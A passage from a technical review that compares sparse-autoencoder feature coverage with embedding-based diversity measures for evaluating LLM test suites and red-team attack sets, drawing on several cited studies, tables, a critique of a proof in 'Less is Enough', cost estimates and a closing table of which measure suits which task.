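This argument doesn't apply when the tester uses another model's SAE, as Bohacek and colleagues suggest for models that lack one. The other model, like an embedding model, then processes the prompts separately from the model being tested, so the only remaining reasons to prefer features to embeddings are that features are finer and have labels.

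### Subject and style

The best evidence that features capture more than subject matter comes from text analysis rather than testing. When Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 written solutions to GSM8K maths problems, ordinary embeddings produced groups based on subject, such as money, travel times or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions did much the same, even when told to group the solutions by their style of reasoning. The researchers then used only the 500 SAE features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". These produced groups based on style, such as solutions that use "first" and "then" and others that use "so" and "since".

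In the embedding space, each style group was only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than a random sample of solutions, while the subject groups were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter. So leaving one of these styles out of a suite would probably change its embedding diversity very little.

The style groups weren't always easy to recognize. When a language model assigned solutions to groups using only the group descriptions, it correctly sorted 55 to 75 per cent of each style group and 42 to 98 per cent of each subject group from ordinary embeddings.

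Jiang and colleagues also searched for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", embeddings returned a text about a corrupted memory, while SAE features returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, features generally matched or beat the embedding methods, and did best on chatbot conversations and similar material, which resembles the data used to train the SAE.

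Red teams face a similar problem, since attacks about many subjects can use the same tactic. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write attacks. The attacks did well on the usual diversity measures but often relied on a small set of tactics, so the researchers introduced a measure of diversity in style and tactics. Feature coverage might also reveal this repetition, but only if the dictionary has features for the tactics that the attacks leave out.

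### Features against clusters as targets for new texts

*Less is Enough* compared the two approaches in its toxicity task. Instead of SAE features, the researchers clustered Llama's activation vectors with k-means and generated texts for clusters with too few examples, using the same number of texts as the feature-based method. A classifier trained with these texts scored 45.57, compared with 50.61 for texts written for random features and 62.60 for texts written for missing features.

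These results suggest that features are better targets, but they provide little evidence about text-embedding models. The clustered vectors came from Llama, which wasn't trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The generator may also have had less information about clusters than about features, which come with a label and example passages. The section on this experiment doesn't include the number of clusters or how their contents were described to the generator. The random features, which nobody had filtered for relevance, beat the clusters by only 5 points, little more than the typical standard deviation for this kind of training.

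The study's main comparison includes a stronger embedding method, SynAlign, which *Less is Enough* cites as an example of maximizing the distances between embeddings. SynAlign scored 58.83 on the same task, 13 points above the cluster method and 4 below FAC Synthesis. With the frozen model, however, it scored 42.68, below several simpler methods and 6 points below FAC Synthesis. The advantage of features therefore depends heavily on the embedding method and on how the classifier is trained.

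The researchers also calculated how well various measures of a generated dataset's diversity correlate with the classifier's score:

| Measure | Pearson correlation with AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.58 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | −0.33 |
| How evenly the text uses word pairs | +0.57 |
| Share of distinct pairs of parts of speech | −0.66 |
| Spread in embedding space (three measures) | Weak and inconsistent |
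| Feature coverage | +0.93 |

The main text describes the correlations for word, syntax and embedding diversity as weak. That is true of the embedding measures, one of which was the mean pairwise cosine distance, but several of the word and syntax correlations are moderate. The embedding measures could still have a moderate relationship with the score. If there were ten datasets, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values between −0.63 and 0.63.

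The comparison also favours feature coverage because it counted only features relevant to toxicity, while the other measures had no such filter. A fairer embedding measure would count only clusters that contain toxic texts in the reference corpus. It is unclear whether the results carry over to testing. Repetition adds little to a test suite, but it may help a classifier learn a distinction, which could explain why datasets with more distinct words did worse.

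### A proof that assumes its conclusion

*Less is Enough* also tries to prove that counting features is more accurate than counting clusters. It links each feature to the cluster that most often contains the texts that activate it. Someone who sees only clusters then has to guess, and treats a feature as covered whenever the suite visits its linked cluster. The error is the share of features for which this guess is wrong:

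$$E = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}|\hat{c}_i - c_i|$$

Here $F$ is the set of relevant features that the reference corpus activates, $c_i$ is 1 if the suite activates feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the estimate of $c_i$ from the clusters. The proposition is that the SAE count is "exact by construction", while the error of the cluster-based estimate is at least the share of features it wrongly counts as covered.

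This is true, but only because the proof defines the correct answer as the SAE count. In the recipe example, role-play texts in the corpus might mostly fall into the baking cluster. A suite with only the plain brownie prompt has a prompt in that cluster, so the guess would wrongly count role-play as covered.

The same argument works in reverse if we treat visited clusters as the correct answer and link each cluster to the feature most often active in it. If the drinks cluster is linked to the cooking-question feature, a suite with only the egg prompt activates that feature, and we would wrongly infer that drinks is covered. Clusters have no error here because we defined them as correct. The proof shows that the two counts can differ, but not which is better at revealing gaps. That requires an independent standard, such as topics labelled by people or a list of known faults.

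### A comparison with independent labels

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used independent labels in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, although for satellite data rather than text. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features on embeddings from AlphaEarth, which describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. Their labels were 159 classes from published maps, such as types of cropland, forest and soil.

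They counted a class as covered if at least one feature, or one of the 64 raw numbers, could separate it from other land with a score of 0.60 or more. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table also shows the results for a stricter cut-off:

| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| SAE, Matryoshka design | 146 | 126 |
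| SAE, BatchTopK design | 140 | 116 |
| SAE, ReLU with penalty | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with fixed random directions | 129 | 110 |

The raw embedding covered more classes than any SAE, and one of the trained SAEs covered fewer than the SAE with random directions. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The SAE features were far more specific than the raw numbers. Benson and colleagues sorted similar classes into 20 groups, and the typical raw number responded to 12 of them. 88 per cent of the Matryoshka SAE's features responded to at most one group, and most of those responded to none. But the same was true of 89 per cent of the features with random directions, so this specificity comes from having few features active at a time rather than from learning the right concepts.

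Coverage here means that a representation can detect a class, not that a test suite includes it. The result still matters for testing, because a tester can't discover that a concept is missing if no feature detects it. However, the criterion disadvantages sparse features, because a feature that is zero almost everywhere must be active on about 30 per cent of a class to reach 0.65. If an SAE has separate features for tropical, dry and northern forest, each may fail this test even though together they detect forest well. A raw number that responds to 12 groups would also be a poor checklist item, since almost any suite would cover it.

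### Access and cost

Embedding diversity needs only the text of the prompts, so a tester can calculate it for a closed chatbot. The result is the same for every model, so it is easy to reuse, but she can't use it to find a gap that matters for one model and not for another. Feature coverage with the tested model's own SAE requires the model's activations, which companies seldom provide for closed models.

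A separate reader model removes this restriction. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to study the answers of closed models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4. But running a model of that size to read prompts takes far more computation than running a typical embedding model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs cost more than ordinary embeddings for grouping and searching texts, but report that SAEs cost 2 to 8 times less than having a language model read the texts and describe how they differ.

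If the tester runs an open model anyway, the SAE adds little computation. Bohacek and colleagues estimate that it adds about one matrix multiplication at one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 65,536 features, this is 4,096 × 65,536, or about 268 million multiplications per token. The model itself needs roughly 8 billion, so the SAE adds about 3 per cent.

Training an SAE costs more, but it only has to be done once. In *Less is Enough*, it took 4.4 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors. The features then need labels, and someone has to review the gaps. For a suite of a few thousand prompts, this review probably costs more than all the computation. Clusters need less review because a tester would normally use a few hundred of them, compared with tens of thousands of features.

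One can also train an SAE on the vectors of an embedding model, which gives separate features without access to the tested model. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, to choose training data. They argue that choosing examples by distance can cover the centre of every cluster and still miss common attributes such as overall colour. Their method matched or beat training on the full data while running more than twice as fast. It also changed its selection criteria during training and avoided picking the same examples repeatedly, so these results don't isolate the effect of the features. Four of the five datasets consisted of images.

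### Choosing a measure

| Task | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find near-duplicate prompts | Distance between individual embeddings | Embedding models are built to judge similarity |
| Choose a varied subset of fixed size | Log-determinant | It penalizes repetition and doesn't level off after a few topics |
| Check the range of subjects, especially for a closed model | Share of clusters visited | It has a fixed scale, and the tester can read texts from the unvisited clusters |
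| Check tone, format or kind of request | Feature coverage, with a reader model if necessary | Embeddings mostly reflect the subject |
| Look for omissions that nobody thought of in an open model | Missing features of the model itself | They suggest concepts that the model may represent and the suite lacks |

To decide whether one measure can replace the other for finding faults, we need an experiment like the one proposed in the fifth section, with embedding diversity as a competing method.

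Testers can also combine the measures. Jiang and colleagues found that combining features with the strongest embedding method retrieved texts better than either did alone. A tester could use embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates, then review the features that the remaining prompts don't activate. Before deleting a prompt, she should check whether it activates a feature that no other prompt does. In the recipe example, the pirate prompt has a similarity of 0.96 to the plain brownie prompt, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.95 could remove it even though it is the suite's only test of role-play.
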